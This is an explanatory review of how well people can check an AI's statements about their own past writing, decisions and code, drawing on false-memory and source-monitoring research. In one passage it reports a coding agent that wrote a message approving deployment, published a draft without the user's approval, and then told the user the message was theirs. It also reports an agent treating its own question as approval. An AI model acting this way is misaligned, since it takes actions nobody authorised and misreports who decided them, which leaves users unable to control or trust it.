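# How Well People Can Check What an AI Says About Their Own Past Work

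## What it means to check an AI's statement about your own work

AI systems that read people's documents, messages and code also make statements about what those people wrote, decided or programmed. An assistant may tell a user "you wrote this sentence", "you approved this change in March" or "your function returns null when the list is empty". (A function is a named piece of a program that takes an input and returns a result, and null is the value many programming languages use for "nothing here".) The attributed person is the one whom such a statement names as author, decision-maker or approver. Very often the same person has to say whether the statement is true, for example when a colleague forwards an AI-written summary and asks "is this right?", or when the assistant asks for confirmation before continuing.

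Language models sometimes make things up about people. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested twelve models by giving them three facts about a simulated user and asking for texts such as a dating profile, a letter of recommendation and a description of the user's apartment. Depending on the model, between 35% and 49% of the claims about the user were based on a stereotype or on nothing. The tasks were partly responsible, since nobody can describe a stranger's apartment from three facts without inventing something, and the rate fell to 27% on the most concrete task. The claims were also more about home life and habits than about past work. These results therefore don't show how often statements like the three above are wrong, but they do show that models tend to invent details when a task calls for more facts about a person than they have.

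### Three questions inside one statement

If an AI tells someone "You approved this change in March," the statement can be wrong in several ways. There may have been no such change, or nobody may have approved it. The approval may have come from a deputy or a piece of software. Or the person may have approved a smaller change in March, or approved this one with a condition that the AI leaves out. A full check has to establish whether the change and the approval happened, whether this person gave the approval, and whether the AI described it correctly.

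The same questions apply to the other two examples. The sentence may not appear in any document, a co-author may have written it, or the person the AI credits may have written it with a "not" that the AI left out. The function may not exist, may be a colleague's, or may return an empty list when the assistant said it returns null.

In real cases, an AI's statement tends to be wrong on one question and right on the others. Willison's *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* describes a case from May 2024 in which Patel, the editor of the technology site The Verge, gave ChatGPT the web address of one of his own articles and asked for a summary. The site blocked ChatGPT from opening its pages, but ChatGPT still produced a summary full of invented details. The article existed and Patel had written it, but ChatGPT's description of it was false.

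*The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) reports the opposite pattern. Dwyer asked Claude Code, an AI agent that edits and runs software, to preview a draft article and list its five worst errors. The agent listed five, then generated the message "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the draft. When Dwyer queried this, the agent replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" Nobody disputed that the message existed or what it said, but the agent had wrongly attributed it to Dwyer.

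Dwyer's follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), collects similar reports from other users. In one, the agent asked whether it should commit its progress (save it to the project's history) and then treated its own question as the user's approval. Edward James Young, a co-founder of Geodesic Research, describes the agent writing messages to itself under the marker that opens a user's turn, and then acting on them. These anecdotes don't show how common the fault is. They are also the easiest kind of case to check, because Dwyer had to remember only what had happened moments before. Someone asked in November about an approval in March would find it much harder.

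A bare "yes" does not show which question a person has answered. A programmer who recognises a function may say "yes, that's mine", and the colleague who asked may take this as confirmation that it returns null. A question can also assume that the work exists, so a journalist can end up answering questions about an article that nobody wrote. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked participants separately whether they remembered working on a text, whether the idea was their own, and whether they had written the wording without AI.

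The three kinds of claim also differ in how hard they are to check. With code, anyone can check the description by running the function on an empty list, without having to remember anything. With writing, a search will usually show whether the sentence exists and how it reads, though in a document with several authors it may not show who wrote it. Decisions are the hardest to check, because an approval may have been a nod in a meeting, which leaves nothing to run or search.

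### Memory, records and reasoning

A person can respond to an AI's claim about their past work in at least three ways. In a memory check, they try to recall the event itself, such as the afternoon of writing, the meeting, or the bug that made the function necessary. In a record check, they look at evidence outside anyone's memory, such as a dated file, an email, a log or a version history (a list of who changed what and when). They can also reason about whether the claim fits, without recalling the event or looking it up. For example, they might think "that sounds like me" or "I would never have signed that off without a test".

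When people try to remember whether they wrote something, they shift into reasoning about it and may not notice. The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell explain why in their encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*. Memories don't normally include a record of where they came from, so people infer the source from features such as the amount of visual detail, usually quickly and without deliberation. Someone can therefore feel that they remember writing a passage when they are relying on little more than a familiar turn of phrase. When Zindulka and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether they had made something alone or with AI, 58% mentioned features of writing style, such as tone, grammar, length, and British or American usage. Some had asked themselves whether they could have come up with the idea.

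Reasoning can be a very good way to refute a claim. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that day. An attributed person can likewise reject a claim that they approved something if the approval is dated to a month before they joined the company. Reasoning is a much weaker way to confirm a claim, and weaker still when the claim comes from a language model. Sun and colleagues classed about a tenth of the models' claims as stereotypes, meaning the model had filled a gap with what is typical of the person's occupation or group. Asking "is this the kind of thing I would do?" will not expose a false claim that describes what such a person would usually do.

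Checking a claim against a record avoids these problems if the record is independent of the claim. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) separates the facts an assistant extracts from a user's messages from the conclusions it draws from those facts, and its interface lets users trace a conclusion to the messages behind it. Users can then check the claim against the original messages, which they would otherwise have to remember.

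An assistant's stored profile of a user is a doubtful record for the same reason. In a small pilot by Sun and colleagues, most models kept adding inferred attributes to the profile round after round, and those that added fastest almost never removed one. The pilot used only two simulated users and a prompt that told the models to preserve earlier entries, so it is weak evidence of how real products behave. Still, an inferred attribute that has been in a profile for months looks much like a fact.

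Even a conversation log may be wrong about who wrote a message. Dwyer suspects that the software around the model sometimes labels the model's messages as the user's, although others have doubted this explanation and the cause is still unsettled. Version histories can also name the wrong author, because a coding agent that saves its work under a user's account leaves the user's name on it.

### Two errors and two rates

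Someone checking an AI's statement about their own work can accept a false statement, which leaves a human-confirmed record of a decision nobody made. They can also deny a true one, which leaves a real decision without an owner, and somebody may reverse it or redo the work.

Suppose an assistant makes ten statements about a person's past work, six of them true and four false, and the person answers each from memory.

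| | Person accepts | Person denies |
|---|---|---|
| Six true statements | 5 | 1 |
| Four false statements | 1 | 3 |

The hit rate is the share of true statements that the person accepts, here 5 out of 6, or 83%. The false-alarm rate is the share of false statements that the person accepts, here 1 out of 4, or 25%. Neither rate means much without the other, because a person who says yes to everything has a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%, and gets six answers out of ten right without checking anything. The likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, measures how strongly a "yes" favours a claim.

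A study by Zindulka and colleagues suggests realistic values for the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Their 184 participants wrote short solutions to everyday and social problems, half of the time with a chatbot, and about a week later saw their own texts mixed with texts they had never seen. The hit rate was 86.9%. The false-alarm rate was 18.2% for texts on topics the participant had not worked on, and 39.2% for texts on topics they had. So the false-alarm rate rises as the false item gets closer to what the person really did. An AI that has read someone's files will tend to make its mistakes on that person's own subjects, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to how often people accept an AI's false claims about their work. Even that figure may be too low, because the researchers put a proper name into each unseen text on a familiar topic, which they note may have made those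 texts easier to reject.

### Why people ask the person named

Even with error rates like these, the attributed person is often the only one to ask. Zindulka and colleagues point out that a human co-author may keep notes or remember their own share of the work, whereas a person who writes with an AI has no such partner to ask. Some facts are also never recorded. Reasons, rejected alternatives and spoken conditions mostly survive in one person's memory, if at all. A version history can show that a function returned null on a given day, but it will seldom show that the author chose null because another program crashed on empty lists.

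Having done the work gives people a measurable advantage in checking it, at least for code. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, argue that someone reading unfamiliar code can only trace it and compare it with the task description, while the person who wrote it can also compare it with what they remember writing, and why. Their 35 participants wrote one short piece of Java by hand and produced another with a chatbot, then searched both for errors the experimenter had planted. On average, they found 11% more errors in the code they had written by hand and finished 20% faster. This advantage is modest, and the study tested only very small programs within a single session.

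The comparison also suggests that the advantage depends on having done the work oneself. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, 2026) found that students who used ChatGPT scored higher on a coding task than students who did not (89% against 69%) but remembered less of it. They scored 41% on an immediate recall test, against 53% for the others, and 39% after 48 hours. They credited themselves with only 45% of the code they had submitted. An AI later describing that code would still call it theirs, but they would remember less to check the description against.

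### What the evidence consists of

There appears to be no published experiment that tested people on an AI's invented claims about their own past work. The nearest is *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), in which 54 computer science students built a small web game. Half used a coding agent that edited the files directly, and half used a chatbot that gave only short generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Straight afterwards, without their code in view, the students saw pairs of snippets that did the same job, one from their own submission and one made by an AI, and tried to identify their own. Guessing would give 50%. Students who had mostly written their own code picked the right snippet 96% of the time, and students who had used the agent did so 59% of the time.

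The experiment is also relevant to checking whether a description is right. The agent group scored 63% on questions about what a piece of their code was for, and the chatbot group scored 86%. Both groups scored about 75% on questions about what would happen to the game if a certain line changed, so using the agent did not weaken every kind of knowledge. The test was in one respect easier than real life, because each student saw the true snippet next to the false one, while an AI's statement usually appears without a true version to compare it with.

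The rest of the evidence is less direct. In laboratory studies of memory, people study words or take turns producing ideas, and later judge what they encountered or who produced it. After hearing "thread", "haystack" and "sharp", for instance, some misremember hearing "needle". In studies of altered answers, researchers show people a changed version of their own choice and see whether they object. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), for example, 50 participants compared pairs of texts and were sometimes shown the one they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Experiments on AI-assisted writing and coding test what people remember or understand of work they made with a machine's help. Surveys of programmers ask how familiar their old code still feels. *Investigating the Impact of Forgetting in Software Development* (2022) notes that one such survey captures only programmers' perception of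 their own forgetting. Newsrooms, clinics and police forces provide real cases of people catching false statements or missing them, but these cases can't give an error rate because nobody can count the false statements that went unnoticed.

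## Theory: how people judge whether a memory is their own

Without a direct experiment on how well people spot things an AI has made up about their past work, any estimate has to start from general research on memory. The source monitoring framework, which Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out in their 1993 article *Source Monitoring*, is useful here. Source monitoring is the process of judging where a memory came from, for example whether a person did something, read about it or only imagined it.

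### Inferring where a memory came from

People infer a memory's origin from its visual detail and from what it contains about time and place, meaning, and their own feelings. They also use traces of mental effort, which psychologists call cognitive operations, such as searching for a word or weighing two options. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and who may conclude that it was on the radio rather than television.

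Memories of things a person saw or heard usually have more sensory detail and a clearer time and place, while memories of things a person thought up have more traces of mental effort. There are exceptions, and Johnson and Mitchell point out that some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. False memories contain less perceptual detail than true ones on average, but this difference is little help in judging a single memory.

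According to Johnson and Mitchell, people usually go beyond a quick judgement when a mistake would have serious consequences. Errors become more common when people are short of time, divide their attention or accept weak evidence, and when the possible sources resemble each other. A request to confirm an AI's summary can easily combine all of these conditions. For example, it may arrive between two meetings, when a "yes" seems harmless, and concern one of several similar reports the person has written. The same person would probably check more carefully if a lawyer were asking.

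Recognising something also takes less information than knowing where it came from, as Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024) explain in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*. So someone can be sure they have come across a recommendation before without knowing whether they made it, argued against it or read it in a colleague's draft. People often then assume the source that seems most plausible. In an example from *Source memory for advertisements*, someone decides that they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. They can conclude this without any memory of reading it. Guessing this way works well only when the true source is the one a person would expect.

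### Familiarity and recollection

Recollection is remembering an event together with details of its setting, such as typing a paragraph on a delayed train. Familiarity is the feeling of having met something before, without remembering when or where. *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* (Parks, Yonelinas and Wahlheim, 2026) gives the example of a traveller deciding whether a black suitcase at baggage claim is theirs. Any similar suitcase will look familiar, so the traveller needs to remember a detail that only their own suitcase has.

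A statement can feel familiar for reasons other than a real memory. One is fluency, the ease with which a person reads or understands something. A text is usually easier to read the second time, so people tend to treat ease of reading as a sign that they have seen it before. But a sentence can also be easy to read because it is short, clear or predictable. Language models write prose that is easy to read, which may make their false claims feel a little more familiar.

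Repetition can have the same effect. Someone who reads an AI's false summary on Monday may find it familiar on Friday and mistake that familiarity for a memory of the work. In *The Seven Sins of Memory*, Schacter would call this misattribution, which means assigning a recollection or an idea to the wrong source. He calls it suggestibility when other people's leading questions or comments implant a memory while someone is trying to remember. An AI can also ask leading questions, such as "You recommended a delay in 2023, is that right?"

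Parks and colleagues propose that three processes decide how people respond to a lure, which is a false test item that resembles something the person really met. The lure may simply feel familiar enough to accept (false familiarity). The person may "remember" details that seem to link it to the original event (false recollection). Or the person may remember what the original was and see that the lure is different (recollection rejection). Their model combines the three in a formula:

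P(accept a lure) = F + (1 − F − R) × Φ(d′/2 − c)

P(accept an unrelated item) = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

F is the probability of false recollection, and R is the probability of recollection rejection. The term d′ is how much more familiar lures feel than unrelated items, in standard deviations, and c is how much familiarity the person requires before saying yes. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability.

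Zindulka and colleagues found false-alarm rates of 18.2% for unfamiliar topics and 39.2% for familiar ones. If participants relied only on familiarity, the formula gives a d′ of about 0.63. If they also rejected a fifth of the false texts on familiar topics because they recollected what they had really written, d′ would have to be about 0.88. With that d′, recollecting the real text for half of the false ones instead of a fifth would cut acceptance from 39% to just under 25%.

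Yes-or-no answers cannot show which of these explanations is right. Parks and colleagues therefore recommend asking people how confident they are, since their model assumes that recollection produces very confident answers while familiarity produces answers with a range of confidence. When fitted to confidence ratings from 11 published studies, the model matched the data closely. In one of these studies, telling people to pay attention to the detail that distinguished true items from lures increased recollection rejection and had little effect on the other two processes. In another, lures that were more closely related to the studied words produced more false familiarity and more false recollection, but no more recollection rejection. The analysis used group averages from experiments with words and pictures, so it may not carry over to individuals judging their own reports.

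### Two accounts of false recognition

Something a person has never encountered can also feel familiar. Most research on this uses lists of related words that lead some people to misremember hearing a word that wasn't on the list, such as "needle". *Creating False Memories* (Roediger and McDermott, 1995) used a list that included "bed", "rest" and "awake" but not "sleep". Two theories dominate explanations of this effect.

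Activation-monitoring theory treats memory as a network in which related words are connected. Hearing "bed" activates that word and, more weakly, the words related to it, so "sleep" receives a little activation from every word on the list even though it isn't on the list itself. Later the person has to work out why "sleep" comes to mind so easily, and if source monitoring fails, they conclude that they heard it. The theory predicts more false memories when the words on a list bring the missing word to mind more strongly.

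According to fuzzy-trace theory, people store both the exact form of an experience (verbatim memory) and its general meaning (gist memory). "Sleep" fits the gist of the list, so people accept it unless they can tell from verbatim memory that it was missing. The theory predicts more false memories when the items share a clearer meaning. It also holds that verbatim memory fades faster than gist, so errors should become relatively more common with time.

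Both theories combine a process that creates errors with another that removes them, and they disagree mainly about what creates them. Chang, Brainerd and colleagues (2025), in *How gist and association affect false memory*, tested this with 55 standard word lists. One list ("navy", "soldier", "rifle" and so on) has "army" as its missing word, and another ("white", "cat", "funeral") has "black". Both lists bring their missing word to mind about equally strongly, but when students rated how well the words on each list fit together in meaning, they gave the army list 6.5 out of 7 and the black list 3.4.

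Across all the lists, gist strength predicted false recognition better than association did, while association better predicted which words people wrongly recalled straight after hearing a list. Confirming an AI's statement is closer to recognition, because the person sees the claim and judges it, so the fuzzy-trace account seems more useful here. The evidence for it is moderate. Gist strength contributed about 11% of the variation in false recognition that the statistical model could explain, over and above association, which contributed under 5%. Charles Brainerd, one of the researchers, is also a founder of fuzzy-trace theory.

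The theories also differ about delay. Activation-monitoring theory needs extra assumptions to explain why time would affect true and false memories differently. Campoy, Linde and colleagues (2026), in *The Deese/Roediger–McDermott (DRM) illusion in short-term memory*, gave 190 students lists of five words and tested them after up to 27 seconds of a distracting task. Recognition of words from the list fell from 93% with no delay to 80% after 27 seconds, while false recognition of the missing word rose from 12% to 28%, even though the researchers had warned the students about such words. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts this pattern. Over delays of days, however, most recognition studies have found that true and false recognition fall at about the same rate. Someone asked about a report from three years ago may therefore not have kept the gist and lost the details to the extent that fuzzy-trace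 theory suggests.

Coane, McBride and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, discuss a third account, global matching, in which a person compares a test item with all stored memories at once and the similarities add up to a feeling of familiarity. Global matching can explain false memories for nonsense words and abstract pictures, which have no gist and no place in a network of words. They conclude that none of the theories readily explains all the results. The debate was still open in 2026, when Parks and colleagues argued that separate groups of researchers had been studying parts of the same problem with different tests. Their model measures how much familiarity and recollection contribute to an error, and is compatible with any of the three explanations of why a lure feels familiar. All three imply that a false claim will feel more familiar the more it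 resembles a person's real work.

### One claim, step by step

Suppose an assistant tells an analyst, "Your 2023 report recommended delaying the launch." The analyst did write a report about the launch that year. The claim may be true, or the report may have described the risks, considered a delay, and recommended launching on time to a smaller group of customers.

The claim feels familiar to the analyst, perhaps because they wrote it. But it would feel almost as familiar if it were false, because they spent weeks thinking about the launch and discussed a delay in the report. According to activation-monitoring theory, writing about risks and schedules activated the idea of a delay. In fuzzy-trace terms, the gist of the report was "I was worried about this launch", and a recommendation to delay fits that gist whether or not the analyst made it.

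Next, the analyst may recollect something. If the claim is true, they might remember defending the delay in a meeting. If it is false, they might remember the smaller group of customers and reject the claim. But they might also remember drafting a paragraph about a delay, which is a real memory of real mental effort, but about an option they dropped. If the analyst recollects nothing, they may ask whether the claim sounds right, and it does because they are cautious and had doubts about the launch.

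| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Strong | Almost as strong |
| Recollection | Defending the delay in a meeting, or nothing | The smaller group of customers, the paragraph about a delay, or nothing |
| Traces of effort | Arguing for a delay | Weighing a delay and deciding against it |
| Reasoning | "I had doubts about that launch" | "I had doubts about that launch" |

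An analyst can clearly tell the two cases apart only by remembering what the report actually recommended. Without that memory, the analyst will probably answer from familiarity and reasoning, which point to "yes" in both cases.

A small diary study suggests that people may find it especially hard to judge claims about options they considered and dropped. In *Recollections of true and false autobiographical memories* (Conway, Collins and colleagues, 1996), two people kept diaries of events and thoughts for five months, recording false entries as well as true ones, and tried to tell them apart seven months later. They wrongly accepted false thoughts more often than false events. Their correct memories of events came with recollection, while their false memories came with familiarity or no distinct feeling. This suggests that people should be suspicious of a claim that feels familiar but brings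 back no details. However, two diarists are too few to show how reliable that warning sign is. People who relied on it would also reject many true claims, since the diarists' correct memories of thoughts came with familiarity too.

### Why an AI's inventions should be hard to reject

These theories lead to a prediction about language models, but it is only a prediction because the experiments behind it used word lists, pictures and diaries, not claims that a model had invented.

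A language model generates likely continuations of the text it is given. If that text includes a person's name, job and subject, a likely continuation is something such a person might well have written about that subject. So when the model lacks a true detail, the one it makes up will tend to fit the gist of the person's work. The model would therefore produce lures like those psychologists construct, but as a by-product of how it works. If so, people who judge an AI's claims by how familiar they seem will accept many false ones.

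Chang and colleagues provide some indirect support. They compared their students' ratings of gist with scores from word2vec, a much simpler language program that learns which words appear in similar contexts from large collections of text. The correlation was 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement. So patterns of word use alone capture a good part of what people experience as shared meaning, and modern language models learn from the same kind of patterns. But the study used lists of single words, and a claim about what a report recommended has much more structure.

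Research with people's own records is closer to the situation of someone checking what an AI says about their past work. In *The Accuracy of Autobiographical Memory* (Merckelbach, Wessel and Horselenberg, 1997), ten volunteers wrote down events from their daily lives for a week. Four months later, they took a surprise test that mixed their original entries with several kinds of false ones, and they quite often accepted the false entries as their own memories. Nobody had questioned them repeatedly or suggested that the events had happened. An AI with access to someone's files could produce similar false statements, and would also present them as facts.

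An AI's summary may make true claims harder to tell from false ones because it rarely repeats a person's exact words. A true claim will then often match only the person's gist memory, as a false one does. Verbatim memory would be more useful if the assistant quoted the sentence it was relying on, since the person might then notice if the wording was not theirs.

The prediction should fail when an invented claim does not fit the person. If a model bases the claim on a stereotype of someone's job, a person who works in an unusual way may find it absurd. The prediction should also fail when a claim contradicts something the person cared about and remembers well, such as a decision they had to defend for months. People are most likely to accept modest inventions about routine work, which may also be the ones they have least reason to check.

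### Why people might do better

Under the source monitoring framework, people should also be good at recognising their own work, because producing something leaves traces of mental effort that reading it does not. *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring* draws this contrast between thinking through a plan and hearing a colleague describe an issue. Laboratory studies of the generation effect, in which people remember words they produced better than words they only read, are consistent with this. An analyst who spent a week deciding what to recommend should therefore remember more about the report than a manager who read it in ten minutes.

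This should raise the hit rate, because the analyst who wrote a report has more chances to recollect something when a claim is true. It could also lower the false-alarm rate in two ways. The analyst is more likely to remember the real recommendation and use it to reject a false one. They might also reject a claim that brings back no memory, thinking, "If I had recommended that, I would remember the arguments about it." This reasoning is sound only for work that would normally have left a memory, and it becomes less reliable as the years pass.

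The predictions about lures and about effort can both be true. Someone may recognise most of their real work and still accept many close inventions when recollection fails. To find out which matters more, researchers could compare how often people accept inventions about work that took a lot of effort and work that took little. If effort protects people, they should accept far fewer inventions about the demanding work.

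Remembering the effort they put into a piece of work can help people recognize it as their own, but only if they put effort into it. People who approved a change with little thought, or let an assistant draft a paragraph, will have to judge an AI's claim about that work mostly by whether what it describes feels familiar and sounds like them.

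## Laboratory experiments with word lists and shared ideas

Psychologists have used two kinds of experiment to measure how much familiarity misleads people and how much effort protects them. Experiments with lists of related words resemble checking whether an AI has described a piece of work correctly, while those in which people produce ideas with a partner are closer to checking whether it has named the right author.

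### The DRM procedure

The Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) procedure is based on word lists that the psychologist James Deese published in 1959. Each list contains the words people most often think of when they hear a particular word, but not that word itself. One list is "table, sit, legs, seat, soft, desk, arm, sofa, wood, cushion, rest, stool". The missing word, "chair", is called the lure.

In the first of two experiments by Roediger and McDermott, 36 students heard six such lists, one word every 1.5 seconds. After each list they wrote down the words they remembered, with instructions not to guess. They recalled 65% of the words they had heard and 40% of the lures. Other wrong words appeared on only 14% of the lists. A few minutes later they rated a mixed set of words on a scale from "sure it was new" to "sure it was old".

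| Word on the test | Students said it was old | Students were sure it was old |
|---|---|---|
| On a list | 86% | 75% |
| Lure | 84% | 58% |
| Weakly related to a list | 21% | Almost never |
| Unrelated | 2% | Almost never |

The same hit rate of 86% can therefore occur with very different false-alarm rates. A "yes" is strong evidence that a word was on a list if the alternative is an unrelated word (a likelihood ratio of 43), but almost no evidence if the alternative is a lure (a ratio of 1.02).

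In the second experiment, 30 students heard sixteen lists of fifteen words. After half of the lists they wrote down what they remembered, and after the other half they did arithmetic. They recalled 62% of the studied words and 55% of the lures. On the final test, they accepted 79% of the studied words and 81% of the lures from the lists they had tried to recall. For the other lists, they accepted 65% of the studied words and 72% of the lures. When students had not heard the related list, they accepted only 16% of the lures, so most of the errors came from hearing the related words.

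For each word they accepted, the students also said whether they "remembered" hearing it, with some detail such as the speaker's voice or the word before it, or just "knew" it had been there. For lists they had tried to recall, they said they remembered 72% of the lures they accepted and the same share of the real words. For the other lists, the figures were 53% for lures and 63% for real words. The two diarists studied by Conway and colleagues did better, because their false memories mostly came without details. An attributed person who says "I clearly remember writing that" may be right, but the clarity of the memory is weak evidence when the claim closely fits the rest of their work.

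After trying to recall a list, students found its lure more convincing, and they later accepted 93% of the lures they had written down. That figure may be partly due to some lures coming to mind easily both times. Still, it suggests that people who repeat an AI's false claim in their own words, such as in an email, may later remember saying it and mistake this for a memory of the work.

### What makes the error more or less common

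Some lists rarely cause false recall. Deese found that people recalled a lure more often when the words on the list made other people think of it, with a correlation of 0.87 across his lists. His "butterfly" list produced no false recall because its words don't make people think of "butterfly", even though "butterfly" makes people think of them. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, tested 36 lists built to produce errors and still found large differences in how well they worked. By analogy, the analyst's report on launch risks should make an invented recommendation to delay much more convincing than one to change supplier.

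Coane and colleagues report that a list of four or five related words is enough to produce the error, and that it can last for weeks or months. A night's sleep doesn't seem to remove it. In *A registered report testing the effect of sleep on Deese-Roediger-McDermott false memory* (2023), Mak, O'Hagan and colleagues tested 488 people, some of whom stayed awake for the twelve hours between study and test while others slept during that time. Those who slept recalled more of the real words and, once the researchers allowed for differences in other kinds of error, more of the lures too.

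Understanding the material well can make people more vulnerable to false memories. Suarez and Beato (2021), in *The Role of Language Proficiency in False Memory*, reviewed eight papers and found that people accept more lures in their dominant language than in a weaker one. In the most extreme comparison, English speakers with no formal training in Spanish accepted 68% of the lures in English and 16% in Spanish, probably because they extracted less shared meaning from the Spanish lists. Experts judging claims about their own subject are like the fluent speakers, although they may also know facts that rule a claim out.

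Distinctive encoding, or attending to what sets an item apart from similar ones, can reduce false recognition. In *Examining the effects of pleasantness ratings on correct and false recognition*, Alvarez-Martinez, Sampedro-Vizcaya and Fernandez-Rey (2024) asked students to rate how pleasant each word was on a five-point scale. Rating the words helped students recognise them later but did not reduce their acceptance of lures. Students who also had to think of one reason for each rating accepted fewer lures than students who had only read the words. Similarly, someone who approves forty changes by ticking boxes may still falsely recognise changes they never approved, while someone who had to write down a reason for each approval would have more to remember.

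### Warnings and source training

Coane and colleagues report that warning people about the lure before they study a list reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Roediger and McDermott informally tried their lists on graduate students who knew what the lists were for and still found a strong effect. A warning before study has no close equivalent in office work, since few people write a report expecting an AI to misdescribe it years later.

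Warnings that come after the false information are more relevant, and most of the evidence on them comes from experiments in which people see an event and are then misinformed about it. *Trained but still tricked* (Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Blank and Launay in which telling people that they had received false information roughly halved its effect. That warning was true and referred to a particular occasion, whereas a standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" is much vaguer, and people who see it every day may stop reading it. Direct warnings can also make people doubt correct memories, which researchers call the tainted truth effect.

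Teaching people about memory in general has somewhat reduced their errors. In one experiment that Bücken and colleagues describe, repeated interviews led between 27% and 56% of participants to accept a childhood event that had not happened. The rate fell back to between 15% and 25% after the interviewers explained that memories can come from outside sources and that people can have false memories. In another experiment, people who watched an educational video correctly answered about 64% of questions on misleading details, compared with 59% for people who watched something else.

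Bücken and colleagues tested training in a situation closer to an AI's statement about someone's past, because their false claim was about what the participants themselves had said. Volunteers, most of them Belgian students, first marked which of 20 childhood events had happened to them. A week later the researchers showed 294 of them five events and falsely told them that they had confirmed all five. Each participant had denied one of the five, either breaking something valuable in a shop or losing their swimming trunks in a pool. After an exercise in imagining the events, 18.4% accepted the false one. Most of these people believed it had happened but didn't report a clear memory of it.

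The next day, half of the participants learned how memories from different sources can be confused, and practised telling apart things they had seen, heard about and imagined. The others learned about music and the brain and played Tetris. Afterwards, 25.5% of the trained group accepted the false event, compared with 25.2% of the others. The researchers had hoped to halve the rate of detailed false reports, and their analysis ruled out an effect that large.

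They suggest several explanations. The training may have been too easy for adults, or may have covered too much at once. People may also have less reason to suspect a claim that seems to come from themselves, which could make a false statement like "you approved this in March" harder to catch. The experiment cannot show whether this is true, because nobody heard the same false claim from another source.

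Participants accepted the true events between 89% and 97% of the time on the last day, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. A "yes" was therefore some evidence that an event had happened, but much weaker evidence than it might seem. The ratio could be higher elsewhere, because the imagination exercise probably raised the false-alarm rate and a few of the "false" events may have happened and been forgotten in the first week. It could be lower with an AI, which can fit its inventions to the person, whereas the researchers used the same two events for everybody.

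When the researchers finally told participants that one of the five events was false, 62% of the untrained group and 69% of the trained group identified it, a difference that could be due to chance. Guessing would have been correct 20% of the time. About a third of participants instead chose an event they had originally confirmed, and they were about as confident as those who chose correctly.

### Whose idea was it?

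Research on authorship began with Alan Brown and Dana Murphy, who in 1989 had groups of people take turns producing ideas. Participants later tried to recall only their own ideas, and then to produce ones nobody had mentioned. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) reports that participants presented other people's ideas as their own in 3% to 9% of cases. This mistake is usually called cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism.

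Brown and Murphy's procedure may have encouraged guessing. They required people to list as many ideas as they had originally produced, so someone who remembered three out of four had to supply a fourth, as Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) point out in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*. But guessing does not seem to fully explain the results. *Simulating performance in unconscious plagiarism* describes a computer simulation in which guessing whatever came easily to mind failed to reproduce people's results. Adding some memory for self-made items made the simulation match how people recall their own ideas.

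Error rates also depend heavily on the task. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, and plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had. In Landau and Marsh's *Monitoring Source in an Unconscious Plagiarism Paradigm* (1997), people solved a puzzle with a partner, and claimed more of their partner's solutions as their own when the two partners' solutions were harder to tell apart. An assistant that drafts in its user's style removes one of the differences the user could have relied on to tell whose work is whose.

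The wording of a question can matter too. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which people more often claimed a partner's contributions as their own when the partner was absent. The difference disappeared when they had to list their own and their partner's contributions separately. Asking someone "Which parts did you write, and which did somebody else write?" instead of "Did you write this?" makes them consider other possible authors.

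Hollins and colleagues give some of the clearest figures for simple turn-taking. In one of their experiments, 19 people each took turns with a partner naming items in categories such as fruit and kitchen utensils. They later listed the answers they recalled in two columns, one for their own and one for their partner's. After a day, they put 9.4% of the partner's answers they recalled in their own column, and 6.3% of their own in the partner's. After a week, the figures were 22.1% and 17.2%. The differences between the two kinds of error could have been due to chance, but the effect of delay was too large for that.

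### Improving another person's idea

People usually edit, extend or argue about a colleague's idea, and this can greatly increase the chance that they will later think it was theirs. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, had groups of four invent new uses for objects such as a brick or a shoe. Participants then imagined some of the group's ideas, wrote down three improvements to others, and did nothing further with the rest. A week later they tried to recall their own ideas.

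In the first of two experiments, each condition contained four of a participant's own ideas and twelve from others in the group. On average, participants claimed as their own 0.26 of the twelve when they had done nothing more with them, 0.50 when they had imagined them and about 1.36 when they had improved them. They also correctly recalled about 2.4 of their own improved ideas. So, excluding entirely new ideas, more than a third of the improved ideas they listed as their own had come from somebody else.

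Perfect and Stark tested whether people claim other people's ideas as their own after improving them because the improvements suit their own tastes. They asked participants to make some ideas more useful to themselves and others more useful to an older adult. Participants claimed both kinds equally often. In earlier work by the same group, people who imagined improvements that somebody else had written did not plagiarise more than usual. Plagiarism seems to increase because producing an improvement leaves traces of mental effort much like those left by having the original idea. In one earlier study, improving ideas twice led to as many as 13 times the usual number of plagiarised ideas, and in another the effect persisted when the researchers offered money for avoiding mistakes.

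Physical effort can lead people to claim someone else's answer as their own, even when the effort has nothing to do with the problem. In Preston and Wegner's *The Eureka Error*, pairs took turns solving anagrams while squeezing a handgrip. They claimed more of their partner's answers when they had squeezed hard during the problem and relaxed as the answer appeared. Similarly, someone who struggled with a broken program for a day before a colleague or an assistant supplied the fix might later remember the struggle and conclude that they had found the fix themselves.

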